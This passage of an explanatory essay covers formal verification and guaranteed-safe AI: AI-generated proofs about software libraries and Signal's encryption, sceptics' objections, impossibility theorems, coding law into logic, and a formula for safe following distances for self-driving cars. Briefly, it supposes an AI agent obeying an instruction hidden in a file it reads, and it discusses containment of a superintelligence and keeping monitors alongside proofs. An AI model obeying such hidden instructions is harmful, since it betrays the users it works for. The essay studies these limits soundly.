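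Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 harnesses covering 123 libraries, in about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports around 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, so people can concentrate on the definition of a normal exit, which is the same for every library.

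The method works on so many libraries because it uses a shared definition, and memory safety is a good property to define once. In a buffer overflow, one kind of memory error, a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside, and an attacker who controls the extra bytes may be able to take over the machine. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes about 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors.

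Trying to write proofs also uncovered bugs. A false theorem has no valid proof, so when a proof gets stuck, the reason may be an input that breaks the program. Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic notes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. In the short run, these fixes may be the project's most useful product, because everyone who updates a library benefits from them.

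The theorem is narrow. A library that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy it, just as the empty-list routine satisfied the careless specification for sorting. Real libraries can also fail without crashing, for example by decompressing a file into the wrong text or accepting an expired password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and explains that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The no-crash theorem rules out a logic bug only if the bug would cause a crash or trip an assertion.

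In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. A program that did nothing would fail that specification. But not all software has a precise public standard, and even for zlib, somebody had to express the standard formally.

The project also covers only a small part of the software that needs protection. Anthropic tests its models on about 7,000 entry points from OSS-Fuzz, roughly 30 times as many as the researchers have verified.

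None of these theorems is about how an AI model behaves. If an AI agent used libexpat to read a company's accounts, a no-crash proof that covered this use would guarantee that a malicious file couldn't corrupt the agent's memory through the library. The agent could still obey an instruction hidden in the file or report the wrong profit. The project also provides little evidence about Claude's honesty, because the method was designed to work even if the prover is dishonest.

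### Why prove things about machine code?

Most of these libraries are in C, but the theorems are about the machine code compiled from it. This makes each proof longer but reduces the trusted base.

A proof about C source code requires a mathematical description of the C language, and it applies to the machine code only if the compiler translates the program correctly. The C standard complicates this by leaving some cases undefined, such as what happens when a signed whole number becomes too large to store. Two compilers can handle such a case differently and both comply with the standard. Compilers also have bugs. A proof about the machine code itself avoids both problems, and the same method works for programs in any language.

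Some projects prove theorems about a copy of the program instead. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite functions from the main Python interpreter in Lean, line by line, and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. They have covered about 16% of the interpreter and collected 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. A copy is therefore a very good tool for finding bugs, but the theorems are about the copy, and only the tests connect it to the program people run.

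Category Labs, which is verifying parts of the Monad blockchain, describes a proof that caught problems in a design but could miss others because the implementation had departed from the proved model. In a separate case, a proof about the C++ code itself exposed undefined behaviour that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. Proofs about source code still leave out supporting software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a bug in Lean's runtime.

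Anthropic and Theorem chose RISC-V, the same open processor design as the xv6 project. Work by Zellic, a security company that has started verifying programs for the x86 chips found in most PCs and servers, shows why. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares two versions of a routine that checks whether two pieces of text match. In musl, a compact standard library for C, the RISC-V version has 14 instructions and four branches. The version in glibc, the library that most Linux systems use, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the x86 processor Zellic chose. Even a trivial program runs that routine before its own first line.

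Zellic's team has proved a security property for a complete x86 program with glibc, from launch to exit. The program may crash during start-up, but the property limits what it can do before then. Every run that reaches the main function must end in a specified way. The team assumes that the processor is the exact model in their test machine, that requests to Linux for memory never fail, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

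Those assumptions are restrictive, but at least they describe the kind of system most people have. Leip quotes Anthropic's admission that most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or ARM chips, with a shared copy of glibc loaded when the program starts, but the October theorems cover RISC-V programs with musl built in, running on a mathematical model of Linux. Compiling the same source for a laptop produces different machine code, and the theorems don't apply to it. Bug fixes do carry over, because they change the source. For most users, the project has so far provided better-tested libraries and a convincing demonstration that proofs of their own versions are feasible.

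### Signal's encryption

A no-crash theorem can be stated without specifying what the program is for. In November 2026 Google DeepMind attempted something harder with AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents based on its Gemini models. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how the agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions.

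Cryptographers had already proved that Signal's protocol has valuable properties. For example, an attacker who steals the key for one session can't use it to read past or future messages. But those proofs cover only the design. A programmer who implements a sound design badly, perhaps by reusing a number that should be random, can still expose everybody's messages, and the program might run for years without crashing.

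Secrecy is also harder to specify than a normal exit, because it concerns what an attacker can learn. One standard definition uses a guessing game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encrypted form of one of them, and has to guess which it was. Random guessing succeeds half the time, so the encryption is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power, the difference

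| Pr(correct guess) − ½ |

is negligibly small. The words "realistic computing power" are essential. An attacker with unlimited time could work out the private keys from the public ones, so any proof that a system like Signal keeps messages secret has to assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. If somebody found a fast way to solve them, the software could match its specification perfectly and the messages would be readable anyway.

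In DeepMind's project, human experts decided what the agents should prove, and the agents wrote the proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that people had to review only about 1% of the codebase, that Signal's staff gave feedback on the method, and that the process took four weeks. DeepMind estimates that such work used to take teams of experts years.

Kohli and Chaudhuri put the finished proof at over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. On either count, 1% is tens of thousands of lines, several times the length of xv6. A team of specialists could manage that, but it is far more than an ordinary user, or a regulator with little time, could check.

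DeepMind also tested whether the specification was strong enough to catch real mistakes. It took two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed and put them back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. These proofs are better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. They also show that the specification isn't so empty that any program would satisfy it. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the test can't reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

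The theorem covers less than "Signal is verified" implies. The agents verified only a harness, a small program built around the parts of Signal's library that set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. The library's other functions and the phone app still need other kinds of assurance. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for so many different things. A Signal user who wants to know what the proof guarantees has to ask which properties and which parts of the program were verified, and under which assumptions.

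A proof that messaging software encrypts messages correctly would not cover what an AI assistant does with them if the recipient uses one to read and answer messages. The assistant would have each message in readable form, as an authorised recipient. It might summarise a message wrongly, or pass it on to a stranger who asked for it. Neither would violate the theorem, because the software would have delivered the message safely to the intended device.

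## The case that proof cannot reach what matters most

Sceptics of formal verification think most of the harm people fear from AI, such as an assistant passing on a private message, happens outside the system that the proof describes. They don't expect better provers to help much, because nobody has a good enough description of the world to prove things about. Their arguments go back to the 1970s, when the debate was about payroll programs and sorting routines.

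### Proofs that nobody reads

Many computer scientists of that time hoped programming would become more like mathematics, with a proof for every program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that these people had misunderstood mathematics. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. A proof makes people confident in a theorem only after other mathematicians have read it, retold it, used it and looked for mistakes in it.
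2. Proofs about real programs are so long and dull that nobody will ever do this.
3. So these proofs can't make anyone more confident in a program.

Flawed proofs have fooled mathematicians. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. Later, an American and a Japanese group proved contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third proof supported the Americans.

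The journal printed replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, and that a vote can't decide which. W. D. Maurer argued that people trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and could come to trust proof checkers in the same way. He estimated that a computer running a million instructions per second could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in under two hours.

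Maurer was right about this, since the kernels of proof assistants now check proofs. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would never approve a complex real-life program, which the verification of seL4 has since disproved. People still argue, find mistakes and slowly gain confidence, as the paper said they must, but they now examine kernels and specifications instead of individual proofs.

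Another of the paper's objections has held up better. Requirements for a program start out informal and the program is formal, so someone has to get from one to the other without a proof. This was already hard for payroll programs. The French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for uphill and downhill. Maurer agreed that nobody can prove what users want.

De Millo and colleagues then argued that if proof doesn't deliver perfection, its advocates have to show that it works better than ordinary testing. In 1979 the advocates had no objective evidence that it did. They have some now, since Claude's attempts to prove libraries free of crashes found hundreds of errors that years of fuzzing had missed.

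The paper also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure a system can't fail remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs shouldn't have any. An AI developer with a proof might be tempted to drop monitoring for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this mistake by keeping monitors and a backup system.

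The paper still annoys people. Omohundro thinks it set computer science back by decades. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton recalls that when an editor chose it for a collection of classic papers, one of the editor's colleagues objected to its polemics.

### A moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 a warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and the station's radar signals were bouncing off it. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

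In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thinks that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the false alarm. A computer acts on a model, and every model has to leave things out to be usable. But the computer's actions take effect in the real world, which includes whatever the model left out. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification that uses the same model, so it can't reveal that the model omits the moon. Cantwell Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

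Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator runs on a model too. For most software, years of use expose what the designers forgot, but nobody could test a national missile defence that way. Cantwell Smith thought that people also rely on partial models, including a general with a few seconds to decide on a launch, so he suggested treaties that would slow the weapons down.

In the reply *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) agrees that such failures deserve concern and points to a catalogue of computer failures with a wide range of causes. A proof might prevent the kind caused by simple carelessness, but other failures were so subtle that only experience revealed them.

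The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is more pessimistic. In a 2020 column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If so, proving that programs meet their requirements would have prevented very few of them. But her claim is about accidents, and attackers often exploit ordinary programming errors, which proofs can remove.

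Cantwell Smith's argument establishes that every proof depends on a model, but some models have to describe far more than others. The model behind a sandbox has to describe a processor and a disk, while the model behind a missile warning has to describe everything that reflects radar, including the moon. He recognised this, and thought modelling had better prospects for warehouse stock or the flight paths of airliners than for negotiations between people in conflict.

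The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that no deduction about an algorithm can guarantee what a machine will do, even in theory. He reasoned that deduction applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, while a program running on a machine is a physical cause. He was objecting to Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that people could in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, replied that Fetzer was wrong to think verification aimed at an absolute guarantee.

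Fetzer's conclusion is true but fairly harmless. It applies equally to pocket calculators, which people trust because they have good evidence that the chips work. The gap between a model and a city or a human body is much larger than the gap between a program and its chip, which is usually small and easy to test.

### The Mars lander

Andrew Dickson, the sceptic Omohundro was answering when he narrowed his plan, applied these arguments to AI in 2024. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer.

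Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed. If verification had removed every software failure and changed nothing else, the failure rate would have dropped from about 50% to about 40%, a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee of success.

His argument against guaranteed safe AI starts from the premise that proofs apply to symbols. A guarantee about the world therefore needs a precise model of the relevant part of it and measurements of its present state. He argues that guarantees against the most serious AI threats won't be available any time soon, because nobody will have the models or measurements they require.

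He supports this with examples from biology. He thinks that predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating her whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single cell, of about two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. They chose an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion more complicated ones. We also lack the measurements such a simulation would need. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

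Disinformation may be even harder to model. A chatbot's developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, so it isn't clear whose minds a formal model should include. A true statement or genuine photograph can also mislead people when somebody presents it out of context.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models and data. The evidence so far fits, since the giant proofs of 2026 are about mathematics and software.

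Dickson demands more precision than some proofs need, though. The proof about the insulin pump needed only an upper limit on how far one unit could lower the patient's glucose, which could be found without simulating her cells. Similar limits are available for doses, speeds, forces and quantities of data. Nobody knows a comparable limit on the harm a new virus could do, or on what a persuasive paragraph could lead its readers to do. Dickson's argument holds for those threats, which worry him most.

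Omohundro's answer, that physicists already know the laws of everyday matter, set off a long argument among readers about how water freezes. One doubted that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen ice could predict how water freezes under pressure. Another thought a magical computer could calculate the freezing point from the known laws, but added that current supercomputers seemed able to simulate only about two of the 16 particles in an oxygen nucleus. Complete laws are of little use to a verifier that can't calculate with them, so even the second reader probably agreed that the known laws wouldn't rescue formal verification.

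### Moving the problem

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that the world model in guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world well enough. He would rather that person list the threats directly and explain why each one would or wouldn't be a problem. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs and has about a million users, and he wants verification to be one of several approaches to AI safety.

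A proof can't make up for doubts about the model. If experts are 90% sure that the model leaves out nothing important, they can be 90% sure, given the proof, that the system is safe, and a longer or more careful proof won't raise that figure.

Replacing one problem with another can still be progress if the new one is easier to solve. For example, engineers can test whether a glucose sensor is ever wrong by more than 15 mg/dL, which is much simpler than testing whether a pump is safe for every patient. Hatfield-Dodds's list of threats would also depend on beliefs about the world, as Dalrymple and colleagues say every approach does. His objection is strongest where nobody has a good way to check the model.

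Three supporters of formal methods, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, have described how hard the modelling is. Their example is a car whose emergency brakes depend on a camera and a neural network, with a specification that roughly requires the car to keep a safe distance from everything else. They see several difficulties with modelling the car's surroundings:

- Nobody knows in advance how many cars and pedestrians will be nearby, or how they will behave.
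- The car's sensors give a partial and noisy picture of its surroundings, and the designers can't even list every variable that matters.
- Models of people written by hand miss much of how people vary, while models learned from data depend on how good the data is and which features the designers chose.

The traditional remedy is to prove that the system is safe whatever happens within broad limits, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues favour for human behaviour. Seshia and colleagues warn that the range of possible behaviour in traffic is so broad that an accident might always be possible. The verifier would then report too many spurious bugs to be useful.

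Suppose two cars approach each other on a two-lane road, each travelling at 25 metres per second, with two metres between their paths. If one driver swerves sideways at two metres per second, she crosses the gap in one second, during which the cars get about 50 metres closer. A car that has to be safe against every such swerve can't use the road. Engineers can prove the car safe by modelling other drivers as never swerving, but then the proof doesn't cover a driver who falls asleep.

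Seshia and colleagues propose using probabilities where there is enough data to estimate them reliably, and sets of possible behaviours elsewhere. They also want software to identify the assumptions about the environment that a system's safety depends on, so that the system can monitor them while it runs. Researchers have done this in simple cases. But a warning that an assumption has failed helps only if there is time to act on it, and on the two-lane road there would be about a second.

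### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted these machines to come with proofs, so that nobody could use AI to design a virus and then print it. Hatfield-Dodds took them to mean that the machine must prove the DNA it makes is safe for humans, which he said would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson read them similarly.

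A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dickson had overstated the proposal, which was for a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro has since responded similarly to Hatfield-Dodds's talk. He says he had in mind a list of approved sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and a proof that no AI could make the machine print anything else.

A list of banned sequences is easy to enforce but also easy to get around. A strand of 200 DNA letters has 600 variants that differ from it by one letter and 179,100 that differ by exactly two, and a ban on the original covers none of them. The engineers could extend the ban to close copies, but it would still miss a new virus that resembles nothing on the list, and new viruses are a large part of what people fear from AI. Allowing only approved sequences would stop new viruses too, but biologists would have to wait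 for the board's permission before making anything new.

In both cases, the proof shows that the machine obeys the list. People judge what belongs on the list by ordinary scientific evidence, so the proof contains no biology and is feasible. The reply therefore succeeds for the synthesiser, and Dickson was wrong to say that such a machine would need simulations of whole human bodies.

The reply doesn't hold for every proposal in the two papers. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also included design software that would refuse to produce a virus without a proof that the virus was harmless. In a passage that Dickson quotes, Dalrymple and colleagues hope to show that the risk of harmful applications for a given sequence stays below a set limit. Both proposals need the biology that Dickson says is missing, because even a nonzero limit on risk has to be derived from a model.

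Another commenter explained why the narrow target is so much easier. An engineer can prove that her program will keep its own memory intact whatever input it receives. To prove that the program will never damage anything else, she would have to show, for example, that no series of innocent-looking requests from it will trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody's database server. Her specification would need to describe every machine the program might contact, including flaws nobody knows about. Biology poses the same problem, and there is no exact code to inspect.

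Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can avoid the problem by building verified tools instead of general AI. Ordinary software probably can't match machine learning at what machine learning does best. A powerful tool is also easy to turn into an agent, because a user can ask it for the best next action, carry that out automatically, and repeat. Omohundro agrees that the conversion is trivial and cites this as a reason to protect the infrastructure any such agent would have to use.

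### Impossibility theorems

Some sceptics go further and argue that verifying advanced AI is mathematically hopeless. De Millo and colleagues used an early version of this argument, citing a result that a computer able to decide the truth of certain simple formulas, up to a thousand bits long, would fill the observable universe even if its parts were the size of protons. Maurer replied that the difficulty of proving every correct program correct doesn't make it futile to prove one.

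The same reply works against arguments from the halting problem. When a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, press reports took it to rule out designing complex AI without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects to that reading because the theorem doesn't rule out verifying systems designed to be verified.

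Newer arguments use the difficulty of computation instead. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that society will demand ever fewer errors as AI becomes more capable, while checking for errors becomes exponentially harder. Its central result is that verifying safety is coNP-complete above a certain level of complexity. A question is in coNP if a "no" answer always has a short proof, such as one input that makes the AI do harm. The coNP-complete questions are the hardest in coNP.

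This is a worst-case result. Some systems are very hard to check, but developers may be able to avoid building them. Yao's further claim that checking takes exponential time depends on the standard assumption that no fast method exists for coNP-complete questions, which is not part of the result.

Yao also argues that at most one policy in 2^(2^*m*) is safe, where a policy is a complete rule for responding to inputs. There are exactly 2^(2^*m*) policies that answer yes or no to every input of *m* bits, so at most one of them could be safe. Likewise, only one of them correctly classifies every input as even or odd, yet any beginner can program it. Rarity would matter if developers picked policies at random, but they use training, and the count doesn't show whether training finds safe policies.

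The claim about society is mostly an assumption. Yao assumes that people tolerate less risk of catastrophe as AI becomes more capable, and concludes that the permitted error must shrink to zero. But a tolerance can keep falling without approaching zero, for example if it approaches one in a million instead. Yao's proof sketch avoids this problem by letting the possible damage grow without limit, although the number of people who could be harmed is finite. The conclusion also requires that even the smallest error carries some risk of catastrophe, but many errors are harmless.

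One of two different results in Young (2025), *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, is about an AI checking that it has understood its instructions. Suppose each ambiguous word has two possible meanings, and the instructions limit which meanings can go together. Young shows that deciding whether any consistent reading exists is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of well-known problems. This too is a worst-case theorem, and a developer can make the problem easier by using fewer ambiguous words.

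Young's other result concerns the meaning of "harm". Let *O* be the truth about whether an action is harmful, and *I* the AI's specification. The entropy H(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(*O*; *I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young states that whenever H(*O*) is above zero,

I(*O*; *I*) < H(*O*),

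so no specification captures the whole concept.

Suppose half of all actions are harmful, which makes H(*O*) one bit. A specification that gives the right verdict 90% of the time, equally often for harmful and harmless actions, removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. One that is always right removes the whole bit, making the two sides of the inequality equal. Information theory alone therefore proves only "less than or equal to". The strict inequality depends on what Young calls the externality of *O*, in effect an assumption that no specification is always right. That is very plausible for a word like "harm", but it is a claim about language and ethics that the mathematics doesn't prove.

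Rather than giving up on proof, Young proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of its software, just as a circuit breaker trips regardless of what the current is for. This is close to Omohundro's narrower plan. To prove that an arm can't push harder than 50 newtons, engineers need a model of its motor, which they can test in a laboratory. They don't need a formal definition of harm, but somebody still has to decide whether 50 newtons is safe for people standing next to the arm.

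## Turning rules written for people into formal rules

A force limit of 50 newtons is already a formal rule, but most rules people care about are in ordinary language, such as a statute, a company's refund policy or a driver's duty to take reasonable care. Somebody has to translate such a rule into logic before anyone can prove that a machine obeys it. Lawyers and programmers have tried this many times, and their experience suggests that they can formalise a rule's structure, but that people still have to decide what some of its words cover and which numbers to put in it.

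Mistakes in translating law into code can be expensive. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically matched data to find people whom the welfare agency had supposedly overpaid. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) recount in *Encoding legislation* that the system's code contained legal errors and the government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts. A class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. A proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the false debts if the specification had contained the same legal errors.

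### Open texture

Suppose a park bans vehicles, an example the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous in 1958. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates, and nobody writing such a rule in 1958 would have considered delivery robots. Philosophers call this open texture, meaning that nothing fixes in advance how a word applies to every new case.

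The rule is easy to write in logic:

for every *x*, if Vehicle(*x*) and InPark(*x*), then Forbidden(*x*).

This is precise, but it doesn't settle whether a delivery robot is a vehicle. An engineer could define a vehicle as anything with wheels that weighs more than 20 kilograms. That would settle every case, but it would also ban heavy wheelchairs. Or she could leave "vehicle" undefined and have the park keeper decide case by case. A proof about the park's automatic gate would then hold only as long as the keeper decided correctly.

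Witt and colleagues point out that legislators may choose vague words deliberately, so that a law can survive changes in technology or so that courts can apply it to facts nobody foresaw. A translation that fixes the meaning of those words removes this flexibility.

Exceptions are much easier to formalise. In ordinary logic, "all vehicles are forbidden" and "ambulances are not forbidden" contradict each other as soon as an ambulance arrives. Defeasible logic, in which one rule can defeat another, avoids this by ranking them:

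*r*: Vehicle ⇒ Forbidden

*s*: Ambulance ⇒ not Forbidden

*s* > *r*

The last line means that *s* wins when both rules apply. Without it, the logic would draw no conclusion about ambulances.

### Three people code the same statute

Witt and colleagues tested how similarly different people would translate the same law. In late 2020 they asked three legally trained research assistants to code parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a language based on defeasible logic. In the first week, the assistants worked alone for up to 7.5 hours on the "fair dealing" exceptions, which let people use a work without permission for purposes such as study or parody. In the second week, they coded other sections after meeting for two hours to agree on the basic terms, called atoms. An atom is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this is a computer program".

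The researchers scored each pair of coders by dividing the number of atoms they shared by the average number each had written. Two coders who each wrote 50 atoms and shared five would score 10%. The researchers scored rules the same way, then tidied up names, tenses and formatting and scored everything again.

| Average similarity | Week 1, no meeting | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
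| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

In the first week, no two coders wrote any rule identically, but many of the differences had no legal effect. For example, one section grants a right over literary works "other than a computer program". One coder put "and not a computer program" into a single rule, while another wrote a general rule and an exception that overrides it. Both versions give the same answers. The experiment was tiny, and because the coders worked on different sections each week, it can't show exactly how much the meeting helped.

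Other differences could change the outcome of a case. One coder treated "research or study" as a single atom, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The Act also lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether copying for study is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, as "shall" requires, and the third wrote them as plain facts. In the rules the paper prints, only one coder included how substantial the copied part was. A program following either of the other versions would ignore whether a student had copied one page or nearly the whole book.

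The coders often marked open-textured phrases, such as "sufficient acknowledgment", with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them. They couldn't ask a judge to settle the meaning in advance, because Australia's federal courts decide only disputes about an immediate right, duty or liability. A later judgment can also change how a section applies, so a translation that was accurate when written can become wrong.

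Programmers used to think of this work as literal translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded a different Australian statute, report that researchers now question that approach and are trying other ways of interpreting the law as they code it. *Encoding legislation* recommends testing the coded rules on cases whose answers are known, and *Explainability by design* (2025) also includes test scenarios in its method. Such testing is sensible, but it covers only situations somebody has thought of, and open texture causes the most trouble in unforeseen ones.

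### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding a law student to the team helps computer scientists turn law into code. The study had 25 participants in 15 teams. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn a short extract from US bankruptcy law into a program that advises debtors.

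Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the extract lists three kinds that normally survive: debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans. A court can still cancel student loans if repayment would cause "undue hardship". Escher and colleagues chose this extract because it combines a clear rule with an open-textured one.

The rule clearly requires each debt to be considered separately. Only two of the 15 programs got this right, one from each type of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought that people could escape a debt arising from fraud by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right" but still thought it was what the text meant. Other teams thought that paying child support made a person ineligible for bankruptcy altogether.

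The law students mostly understood the law, but they passed it on in outlines and flowcharts that left gaps, such as how to treat a debtor with two kinds of debt. In half of the mixed teams, the law student didn't help test the program. Formal verification wouldn't have caught these gaps, because the flowcharts were in effect the specification the program would have been checked against.

"Undue hardship" caused a different kind of trouble. Most US courts require the debtor to prove three things: that she couldn't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that she has made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in two of the federal circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. The teams handled the phrase in several ways:

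- Six teams of computer scientists copied it into a question, so the program asked debtors whether repayment would be an undue hardship.
- Two borrowed a definition from disability law that was written for employers.
- One left hardship out, so its program treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.
- Five mixed teams turned the courts' tests into stricter and more clear-cut ones.
- One mixed team left the question to an outside lawyer.

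The five mixed teams recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. They made it stricter because they thought computers were best at applying clear rules, and this produced a harsher law than the one courts apply. Referring the question to a lawyer left the law unchanged. Copying the phrase also left it unchanged, but gave the decision to a debtor who probably did not know how courts use the words.

The participants were students who worked for about three hours, so their programs resemble hackathon projects more than tax software that a company has refined for years. The trials also took place in 2021, before programmers had capable AI to help them. Better tools and more time should remove most of the mistakes about the clear rule, but not the difficulty with "undue hardship", because the courts themselves disagree about it.

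### A formula for reasonable care

Engineers can also replace a vague word with a formula. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Mobileye, which makes driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) aims to formalise the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others.

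"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" aims to prove that a self-driving car will never *cause* an accident. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in one, because no car can be safe against every swerve by another driver. The proof therefore requires a formal definition of fault. The first attempt held a car responsible if it hit another from behind. This fails if the car in front rolls backwards down a hill, so the definition had to be refined.

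For two cars travelling in the same direction, the informal rule is to stay far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes hard. To make this exact, suppose the rear car travels at speed *v*₁ and the front car at *v*₂. The front car suddenly brakes, slowing at a rate of at most *b*₂. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate of up to *a*, and then it slows at a rate of at least *b*₁. The minimum safe gap is

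*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*₁ − *v*₂² / 2*b*₂,

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at 3 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers about 10.4 metres before it starts braking, by which time it has reached 21.5 metres per second. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be about 43 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the gap has to be only 24 metres. Other assumptions about the front car give other answers:

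| Rear car's braking | Front car brakes at 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | Front car stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 43 m | 48 m | 68 m |
| 6 m/s² | 24 m | 29 m | 49 m |

The same theorem covers every entry in the table. If the rear car brakes as required whenever the gap is too small, and the front car never reverses or brakes harder than assumed, the rear car won't hit it. The proof uses induction. The situation starts out safe, and whenever it becomes dangerous, the required response prevents a collision until the situation is safe again or the rear car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies rules of this kind, including a version for cars driving towards each other.

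No theorem can determine the right gap between cars, because a larger gap is safer but reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are five metres long, a lane can carry about 2,500 an hour with 24-metre gaps and about 1,500 with 43-metre gaps. The smaller gap is safe only if the rear car can reliably brake at 6 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that if the rear car allows for extremely hard braking by the car in front, its assumptions will nearly always hold, but it will drive so defensively that it disrupts traffic. They want regulators to set the values that the cars assume.

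The judgement about what is "reasonable" therefore lies in the choice of four numbers. This is an improvement, because engineers can measure brakes and response times, and the public can see which values a car maker has chosen. But people still have to make that judgement. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the theory, explains that these rules turn future safety into a condition the car can check now, and that this requires assumptions about what other vehicles will do.

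### Who chooses the numbers?

The most useful criticism came from a joint project funded by Intel, which was developing the rules with Mobileye. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that the formula misses some collisions because it only compares where the two cars finally stop.

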